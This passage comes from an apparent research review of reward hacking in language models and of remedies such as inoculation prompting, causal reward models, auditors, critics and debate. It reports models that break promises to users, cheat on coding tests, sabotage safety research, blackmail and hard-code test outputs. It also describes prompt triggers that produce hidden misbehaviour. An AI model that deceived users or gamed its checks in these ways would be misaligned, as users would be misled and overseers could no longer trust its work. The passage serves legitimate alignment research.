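Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before training on any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behavior. This is consistent with the model having already assumed that the grader rewarded finishing. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise nine times in ten, even though it also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only this last result would have thought the model trustworthy.

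Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two further models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Learning to cheat increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so both models had become more responsive to the grader's preferences in general.

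These results count against the view that reinforcement learning gives models only task-specific habits. They don't refute Turner's prediction about reward optimisers, because neither test requires the model to give up the task for the reward. The model loses nothing by switching quotation marks, and a model that breaks its promise still completes the task.

The evidence on o3 also comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and models didn't always recall the implanted beliefs while working on tasks. Other evidence doesn't depend on implanted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that signs of grader awareness appeared inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader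 changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests the model had been earning some of its reward by taking the grader into account.

These findings may not extend to human approval. The documents about o3's grader described an automated process that scores code, which is easy to distinguish from the user. When users' own ratings are the reward, the user is the grader, so pleasing one means pleasing the other. A test would have to make the model choose between a response that users would reward and one that serves them better, such as a false booking confirmation and an honest error message. These experiments didn't include such a test.

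### When hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to hack its reward can also misbehave in ways that have little to do with pleasing a grader. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for a narrow fault that spreads into broad misbehaviour. Sabotaging research wouldn't obviously win anyone's approval, so reward-seeking alone doesn't explain the sabotage.

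Further training on human approval only partly removed the misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the model learned to hack, Anthropic's team trained it with RLHF on chat-like prompts. The misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The team got better results with a simpler remedy called inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that the hack was allowed. The model still learned to hack, but Dubiński and colleagues report that its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

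MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to associations the model learned from ordinary text, where cheating and bad character tend to go together. Rewarding a forbidden cheat therefore also strengthens a broader tendency to behave badly. If the prompt permits the hack, the model can earn the same reward while following instructions. This supports part of Turner's argument, because the same reward for the same hack had different effects depending on how the model understood what it was doing.

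*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both the spread from cheating to wider misalignment and the remedy outside Anthropic. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail, and gave it hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on tests that included blackmail and framing a colleague. With an added prompt that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models cheated just as much but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

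The hints and broken tests made hacking almost inevitable, so we can't tell from these experiments how often ordinary training would cause the problem. Whether the remedy works may also depend on the model. Jose and Stastny note that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from it.

### Gaps in the remedy

Inoculation prompting works only if developers know in advance which training tasks need the prompt. Jose and Stastny therefore asked whether a model could learn beforehand that reward hacking was acceptable. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that said reward hacking usefully helps developers find vulnerabilities. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, held to that view in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably.

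Yet after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than a model without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. The documents had already made the model somewhat worse on one test before it learned to hack, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

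Documents did work when they created a new association. After Llama was trained on documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, learning to hack made it reason that way more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a link between two ideas more easily than they can override the existing link between hacking and bad behaviour. They tested one model, and acknowledge that more or better documents might override that link.

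This complicates the o3 results a little, because Højmark and colleagues also used synthetic documents to change the models' beliefs. They measured behaviour directly instead of relying on the models' stated beliefs, so a large gap is still informative. A small gap is harder to interpret because it could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't change its beliefs deeply enough.

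Dubiński and colleagues found a different gap in inoculation, which can leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. In one experiment, they had GPT-4.1 generate wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. When the prompt appeared again at test time, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none under similar prompts that asked for obvious or right answers.

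The triggers can be hard to predict. In another experiment, models were trained with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. Some also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A developer who tested only with ordinary prompts would have missed this behavior.

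Anthropic's models may be less affected because they learned by reinforcement learning from their own answers and reasoned before answering, whereas Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. When GPT-4.1 trained on another model's wrong answers, the rate under the original prompt was 21.6%, nearly twice as high as when it trained on its own. Including written reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training data cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Reward hacking may also be less strongly associated with bad character than the behaviours in these experiments, which would make it easier for a prompt to excuse.

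## Can a reward model be trained to score what matters?

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from a hack, but training still rewards the hack. Developers can also try to improve the reward model so that it scores the qualities people were judging rather than features that merely correlated with them.

Suppose a reward model learns from 100 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer. People always choose the correct one, which is also the longer one in 80 cases. A reward model that scores answers only by length will predict 80% of the choices. Suppose we then add 60 comparisons in which the shorter answer is correct. Favoring the longer answer now predicts only 80 of the 160 choices, no better than chance.

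A real reward model would also detect some signs of correctness, though less reliably than length. Suppose it can identify the correct answer 70% of the time, whatever the lengths. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first 100 comparisons train it to give 1.39 points for being longer (the natural logarithm of 80/20) and 0.85 points for looking correct (the natural logarithm of 70/30). A long answer that looks wrong therefore scores higher than a short one that looks right. With the extra 60 comparisons, the model gives no points for length and still gives 0.85 for looking correct. More comparisons of the original kind would only have confirmed the 1.39 points for length.

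### Comparisons that defeat the shortcut

Anyone who suspects that a reward model favors length can deliberately collect extra comparisons to correct for it. Doing the same for features nobody has thought of is harder. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) approaches this problem by moving answers between prompts. It combines each example in a preference dataset with two others chosen at random, so each prompt has its own preferred and rejected answers plus four written for other prompts. It then labels any answer written for the prompt as better than one that wasn't, and any two answers written for other prompts as tied. If the prompt asks how to boil an egg, even the rejected answer about eggs is labeled as better than a long, neatly formatted answer about income tax.

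Each original comparison yields eight new wins and six ties. In the eight wins, originally preferred answers make up half the winners and half the losers, so picking the longer answer is correct about half the time. If the longer answer wins 80% of the original comparisons, picking it would be correct in about 53% of the original and new wins combined.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons and added only new ones that an ordinary reward model predicted badly. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although it fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning questions. A policy trained on the new reward model's choices wrote answers 29% shorter. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

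Most of that last gain may have come from length alone. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3% in the same comparison. An artificial test gives better evidence that the new method handles other features. The researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. The ordinary reward model then favoured answers with that phrase, and the new one favoured them less.

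Liu and colleagues argue that their additions eliminate the influence of any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. But a reward model could learn to check whether answers are on topic and, when both are, score the longer one higher. That rule gets every added comparison right and still favors length in the original ones. The shorter answers suggest that this didn't happen much, but the training data don't rule it out. The method also can't address agreement with a user's mistake, because whether an answer agrees depends on the prompt.

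*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) rewards relevance directly by adding a training signal based on how well an answer predicts the prompt it came from. This improved RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% over an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model. Padding that could fit any question would gain nothing from this signal, but flattery tailored to the user might.

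Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, added comparisons between answers that are both on topic. Their method, Crome, has a language model list the qualities that matter for each question, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. If a rewrite adds a factual error but keeps the length the same, the reward model can't use length to tell which version is better.

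Rewriting often changes other things too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore puts pairs of answers under an unrelated question as well and labels them as ties. Clarity about eggs is worth nothing in reply to a question about tax, but the difference in length remains, so the reward model learns not to reward it there. If d is the gap between the two scores and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), each tie adds this to the training loss:

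−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. The ties leave the same loophole as RRM's, but the rewritten pairs narrow it.

Srivastava and colleagues trained all three kinds of reward model below on the same original comparisons, starting from the same 9-billion-parameter model. The figures show the percentage of RewardBench comparisons each model got right.

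| Type of question | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

Crome was also more accurate than RRM under 21 of 23 kinds of change that should make no difference, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. But these changes still reduced its accuracy by about a fifth, and RRM's by slightly more than a fifth. The downstream tests used best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers, which is much weaker optimisation than a long reinforcement learning run.

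Crome relies on a language model to list the features that make an answer good, though the developer doesn't have to list the spurious ones. If the language model lists thoroughness, the reward model will learn to reward it whether or not people value it. The choice of language model also affects how well Crome performs. Its average lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) wrote the examples instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

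### A penalty for using a named feature

When developers do know which feature to distrust, they can leave the data alone and penalise the reward model for using it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into groups by the feature, for example by length, and add a term to the training loss:

loss = −log P(preferred answer over rejected answer) + λ × sum over pairs of groups of MMD(scores in one group, scores in the other)

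MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, in spread as well as in average. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model does best when it predicts people's choices while giving long and short answers the same distribution of scores.

Taken literally, this penalty would apply even to a perfect reward model. In the first 100 comparisons above, 80 of the longer answers and 20 of the shorter ones are correct. A model that gave 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one would average 0.8 on the longer answers and 0.2 on the shorter, so the penalty would push it to ignore some real quality. Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version, which compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. That version would not penalise the perfect reward model.

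In their test of sycophancy, each prompt asked a question and tentatively suggested the correct answer. The preferred reply began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs, and the rejected reply began with it in the other 20%. After ordinary training, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled replies to 92.7% of the test questions. The simple penalty reduced this share to 62.6% and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%, as expected from the argument about correct answers.

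These figures are weak evidence about sycophancy. Because the user's suggestion was always correct, the phrase was true, and the test measures a verbal habit rather than willingness to endorse a mistake. The measure is also lenient, because a policy that used the phrase in 49 of every 50 replies would score zero.

The conditional penalty can also make a model less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 59–79% to at least 97%. On film reviews, it lowered average accuracy from 74% to 59%, while the simple penalty raised it to 88%. The researchers leave the reasons for future work, so a developer would have to try both penalties and would need reliable labels to choose between them.

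A similar remedy works on a finished reward model. A typical reward model computes its score by multiplying an internal representation of the answer by a fixed list of weights. *HARVE* (2026) finds directions in the representation that separate hacked answers from matched good ones and removes those directions from the weights, without retraining. It improved robustness across eight reward models on a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of hacked and good answers. But both methods need somebody to identify the problem first, and nobody would have listed goblins as a problem before OpenAI's safety researcher noticed them.

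### Keeping only what predicts the choice

An older proposal tries to discard irrelevant features without naming any. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, make the reward model pass everything it knows about an answer through a narrow internal summary, and choose the summary S to maximise

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the prompt and its answers, Y is the person's choice, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors summaries that predict the choice, and the second penalizes any other detail they keep. In practice, the reward model adds random noise to the summary and is penalized for making it precise, so training favors keeping only the details that help predict the choice.

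Length does help predict people's choices, though. In the original 100 comparisons, knowing which answer is longer gives 0.28 bits of information about the choice, while the sign of correctness that works 70% of the time gives 0.12. The length signal also carries less information unrelated to the choice, so a reward model that has to compress would keep length first. The method removes details unrelated to people's choices, but spurious features are by definition related to them.

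The best evidence for InfoRM fits this reading. Miao and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model in place of people, and they deliberately reversed a quarter of its labels. As training continued, the larger model's scores fell for policies optimised against an ordinary reward model but kept rising for those trained with InfoRM. Compression makes it harder for a reward model to memorise random mistakes such as these reversed labels, but it would not remove a shortcut that most labellers share.

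Hacked answers also showed up as outliers in the compressed summaries. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a warning signal. The method measures how far each answer lies from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning, allowing for how those answers are spread, and flags it if fewer than 1% of them should lie farther out. A developer can stop training when the flagged share climbs, or penalise distance during training.

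Outlier detection flags unusual answers, whether or not they are bad. It may flag a new and better way of explaining something, and it may miss a false "Your table is booked" because that reads exactly like the policy's earlier, true confirmations.

### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can average the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors cancel. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that such ensembles reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, policies learned to exploit mistakes that every member made.

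Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Dividing σ² by this gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well. In one of their tests, four reward models did as well as about 1.5 independent judges. If the models have equal variances, that implies a correlation of about 0.56 between them, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1.8.

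The error that remains after averaging judges' scores matters more when those scores are used to select an answer. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the scores have no constant bias and their errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, picking the highest-scoring of K answers overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the judges' average error. If each judge's error has variance σ² = 1 and K = 32, the limit is 2.6 points for one judge, 1.3 for four independent judges and 2.1 for four judges equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones. The limit keeps rising as K grows.

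The scores from a group of reward models can't show how large their shared error is. Suppose four models all give a long answer 8 and a short one 6. The scores would be the same whether the long answer is two points better or the answers are equally good and all four models overrate length by two points. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, because disagreement between the models measures only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces.

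In their most careful experiment, Afrin and Shihab had five reward models score 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the test problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using a single reward model gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points less often, on average. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or giving more weight to reward models with less correlated errors, didn't clearly pick better answers than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the size of these effects may not carry over to stronger models.

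### Looking for failures as the policy changes

Most of the methods so far complete the reward model before policy training begins, but the policy then moves towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The oldest remedy is to keep collecting labels. Developers sample answers from the current policy, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model and then continue training the policy.

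Fresh labels can supply the missing 60 comparisons even if no one suspects that length is the problem. Once a policy has learned to pad, its outputs will include long, empty answers alongside shorter and better ones. People who see both will often choose the shorter, as they did in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Developers would learn most by sending the highest-scoring answers for labelling, because optimisation concentrates the errors there. But the policy can go wrong between rounds of labelling, and if the labellers like the padding, new labels will only reinforce the old ones.

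Automated search can find failures sooner. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) adds deliberately misleading answers to the reward model's training data, and reports that this makes the reward model more robust and improves the policies trained with it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to work alongside the reward model. In the first stage, a "Hacker" policy learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being detected by an "Auditor", while the Auditor learns to detect the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity.

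Only some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are hacks, so the researchers need a way to choose examples of cheating. For each prompt, they take the direction in the reward model's internal representation that leads from the rejected answer to the preferred one. A Hacker answer counts as suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred answer but lies in a different direction. The Auditor trains on these examples and on preferred answers that have passed a separate quality check.

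In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on a reduced reward:

reduced reward = R × A^γ

R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how heavily suspicion counts. With γ = 1, an answer that scores 6 but has only a 20% chance of being genuine gets 1.2, while one that scores 4 and has a 90% chance gets 3.6. The formula works as intended only with positive scores, because a suspicious answer with a score of −6 would improve to −1.2. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

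Beigi and colleagues compared their method with several others on three models. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. "Retrained reward model" means they added the Hacker's outputs to the reward model's training data and used no Auditor. Code gaming includes tricks such as hard-coding a test's expected output.

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Code gaming (%) | Programs that pass held-out tests (%) |
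|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| InfoRM | 43.7 | 65.2 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The other methods reduced sycophancy but lowered helpfulness by 9 to 14 points, while the Auditor lowered it by less than one. Even so, the policy trained with the Auditor gamed code nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The Auditor also had an advantage from outside the contest, because the researchers had checked its examples of good answers against the truth. Afrin and Shihab show that an ensemble lacks this kind of outside evidence. The Auditor doesn't change during the second stage, so a policy that finds a trick the Hacker missed may keep using it.

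### Replacing approval with written standards and tests

Developers can also write down what an answer must do instead of asking people what they like. A rubric lists these criteria, and a language model usually decides which ones an answer meets. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes rubrics as a common way to grade work that is only partly checkable, such as conversations with patients and attempts to reproduce research. An automatic check goes further by using a program to test the result.

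For the restaurant booking, a rubric might check whether the assistant clearly states the outcome. A false confirmation would pass that rubric, but it would fail a check that searches the restaurant's system for a Friday reservation, because that check depends on the booking itself and not on the assistant's account of it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, applies the same principle. It tests whether an agent has upgraded a piece of software by getting the version number from the running application instead of the configuration file, which the agent could edit without upgrading anything.

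*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* tries to bring rubrics closer to such checks. One component gathers evidence from the final state of the system and the record of the agent's actions, and another compares each claim with its source before the claim can affect the grade. This would catch the false booking if the evidence included the restaurant's system, but a grader that saw only the conversation could not check the booking any more than the user could.

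Rubrics and checks are proxies too, and agents game them. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, researchers trained an agent with reinforcement learning, using an automatic checker as the reward. The checker relied partly on a language model, and the agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complicated code until the language model accepted wrong results. Because the researchers had noticed the strange outputs, they were able to stop this by adding a style check.

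Checks that involve no language model can also be gamed. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) cites an audit that found hackable checks in more than 15% of tasks across five benchmarks for agents that work in a terminal. It explains that long tasks make this worse because an agent has hours to inspect the files and tests around it, and because attempted hacks used only 5 to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Careful design can help. In SWE-Marathon's own audit, agents tried to game 15 of 20 tasks, but no attempt earned a reward. Multi-step SWE tested its checks during development by attacking them, and it runs agents' code under an account that can't read the expected answers or write to the reward file.

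Checks can also reject correct solutions. *Veritas* (2026), which studies how to get AI systems to write reliable checks, finds that the finished checks err mainly in this way. This is safer than accepting wrong solutions, but in training, a policy would learn to produce the particular kind of correct solution that the check accepts.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) concludes that tests, rubrics and reward models are all "proxies for intent, never the intent itself", and that developers will have to keep improving them as the systems they judge improve. It also calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained optimisation against an imperfect objective. That second claim is harder to defend, because the theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't imply that training will find a harmful hack, and the agents in the SWE-Marathon audit looked for one and failed to find it. But the audit's checks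 were for programs, where developers can state much of what they want in advance, and nobody can write an equally complete test for good advice about a marriage.

### What causes approval and what makes an outcome good

For advice like that, developers still depend on people's choices, and better reward models can only recover information that those choices contain. The causal methods do this by estimating how approval would change if one feature of an answer changed and everything else stayed the same. This helps with length and jargon because people don't seem to favour either for its own sake, so a reward model that stops rewarding them comes closer to what people would approve of on reflection.

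A reward model that learns only the true causes of approval may still overreward confidence. Suppose labellers overrate confident answers by two points. An experiment that rewrites answers in a more confident tone will correctly show that confidence causes approval, so the model would keep rewarding it. Afrin and Shihab's argument applies to people as well as to reward models, because if all the labellers share the error, their choices are the same as if confidence really were worth two points.

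A developer can still remove the preference with a penalty like the one in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. The paper's causal diagram includes an arrow for human bias that runs directly from the unwanted feature to the label. But the developer has to decide which features belong on that arrow, because the labels don't show this. The paper defines "true" in a footnote as what the user believes to be true.

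Removing a feature can also be a mistake. If confident answers are correct more often, a reward model that ignores confidence loses useful information. Checking whether confidence predicts correctness requires an answer key or some other record of outcomes. If labellers missed something altogether, like the security flaw in Lang and Forré's example, their choices show no preference about it that could be corrected.

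## Can people be given a better basis for their approval?

Developers can change what people know when they judge, instead of correcting for their mistakes afterwards. They can show people the consequences of a piece of advice, help them find mistakes, ask them to approve each step before they see how it turns out, or try to uncover information stored in the model itself.

### Rating advice after its consequences

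*RLHS*, the paper with the simulated shop, attributes much of the harm from approval training to its reliance on foresight. People who rate advice right after reading it are rating their prediction of how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the cheapest one doesn't have it. On the shop's scale, the cheapest suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant admits that the television lacks 8K, the customer buys nothing and expects 0. If the assistant claims that it has 8K and the customer is 95% sure of this, the customer expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 from buying it. Training on ratings given at this point rewards the false claim. Once the television has arrived, the false claim is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0.

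The paper expresses the difference as two expected values, where U is how well things go for the user after the conversation:

foresight value = expected U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U, given what a separate model of the world predicts

The assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic. If developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the assistant can't influence that model in this way. The assistant's words still affect the hindsight value through what the user decides to do, which is the effect that training should reward.

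The method simulates the consequences of advice, because letting people follow bad advice to see what happens would be slow and unethical. After each conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and the world model determines whether the purchase meets the customer's need. The customer judges which of two conversations was better only after this step. The rest of the training is standard PPO or DPO.

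When trained with PPO on immediate ratings, Llama 2 led customers to decisions with an average true value of −0.71. With hindsight ratings, the average was 0.18. Customer satisfaction fell from 0.97 to 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1, as we would expect when ratings are no longer based on false promises.

The training involved no people, but the researchers tested two trained versions of Llama 3 on 200 participants. Each participant asked one version about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements and chose to keep or return it. Finally, all participants rated the assistant again.

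| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two assistants about equally, although one was leading its customers into bad purchases. That assistant's immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with the true value of the decision. A company that collected only thumbs-up ratings at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

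An AI model writes the simulation and can get it wrong. To test how much this matters, the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own model, which has 7 billion parameters and simulates outcomes less accurately. The true value after PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them.

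The assistant could still exploit existing errors in the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand of television lasts twenty years, recommending that brand will earn good ratings however the assistant words the advice. The protection would also fail if the simulator treated claims in the conversation as true, or if training updated the simulator along with the assistant and rewarded both for good simulated outcomes.

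The shop also made simulation easy, because a table listed every feature and a purchase either met the requirement or didn't. Advice about a career has consequences over many years. *RLHS* proves a limit on how much the consequences beyond a simulation of N steps can change the comparison between two policies:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards differ by at most 1 per step, the limit is 9 with no steps simulated, about 2.5 with 12 steps and about 0.7 with 24. This assumes that the simulation stays accurate throughout, which is harder the longer it runs.

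People looking back also learn little about opportunities they missed. Those in the study who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before their second rating, so an assistant could have talked them out of a good purchase without losing approval. The booking model that discouraged users from travelling might avoid disapproval for the same reason. If advice changes what someone wants, they will also judge it in hindsight by their new preferences. Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries until she was content with fast food, would look back and give the assistant an excellent rating.

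### Critics that point out mistakes

When a mistake is already in the output, people don't have to wait for its consequences, but they do have to find it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to find faults in ChatGPT's code. It reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and explains what is wrong with them.

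OpenAI trained the critic with RLHF too, so it could have learned to write convincing complaints about bugs that don't exist. To reduce this risk, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and explain each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. They also tried to choose bugs that an existing critic would miss at least once in three attempts. Critics that learned only from unaltered code did much worse. The team suspects this was because contractors agreed less about which critiques of that code were good.

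Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human critics did. This is stronger evidence than the contractors' preference because the researchers knew where those bugs were.

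The team then ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques rated them that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted false complaints.

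False complaints are the main weakness of the method. CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did, and its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted some of its comments, and the resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer false claims.

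McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on ratings that people made with a critic's help, because the full comparison would have been too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, but note that critics may introduce biases of their own while removing human ones. If every contractor uses the same critic, its mistakes are repeated across their labels.

### Does debate make judges more accurate?

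A contractor who judges an AI's answer with help from a single critic hears no reply to the criticism. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the debater with the true answer should have an advantage even when the judge couldn't have found that answer alone.

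Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate, and notes that many human errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a finding that judges agree more often with stronger consultants and so become less accurate. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because ordinary assistants don't argue for a wrong answer half the time. A more informative test would compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy without any help.

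*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and several AI judges. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose which of two statements they thought was true, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

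| Judge | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, voting | Debate | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The 16-point gain for individual people is statistically significant, but it looks larger than it is because they started well below the 50% that guessing would give and ended less than eight points above it. The consultancy group ended nine points lower than the debate group, but with fewer than a hundred people in each, that gap could easily be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a separate experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9% while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Together, these results suggest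 that debate helps people by a modest amount.

Debate could also make people more confident without making them more accurate, so Carro and colleagues checked whether confident judgements after a debate were more often correct. Of all the human judgements they pooled, 61.3% were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the judgements. A developer could get more accurate labels by keeping only confident judgements, but about a quarter of them would still be wrong. A policy trained on those labels might also learn which arguments make people confident in wrong answers.

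Pooling judgements helped more than discussing them. Weighting each person's vote by their confidence gave the highest human accuracy. When people talked the debate over in small groups, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

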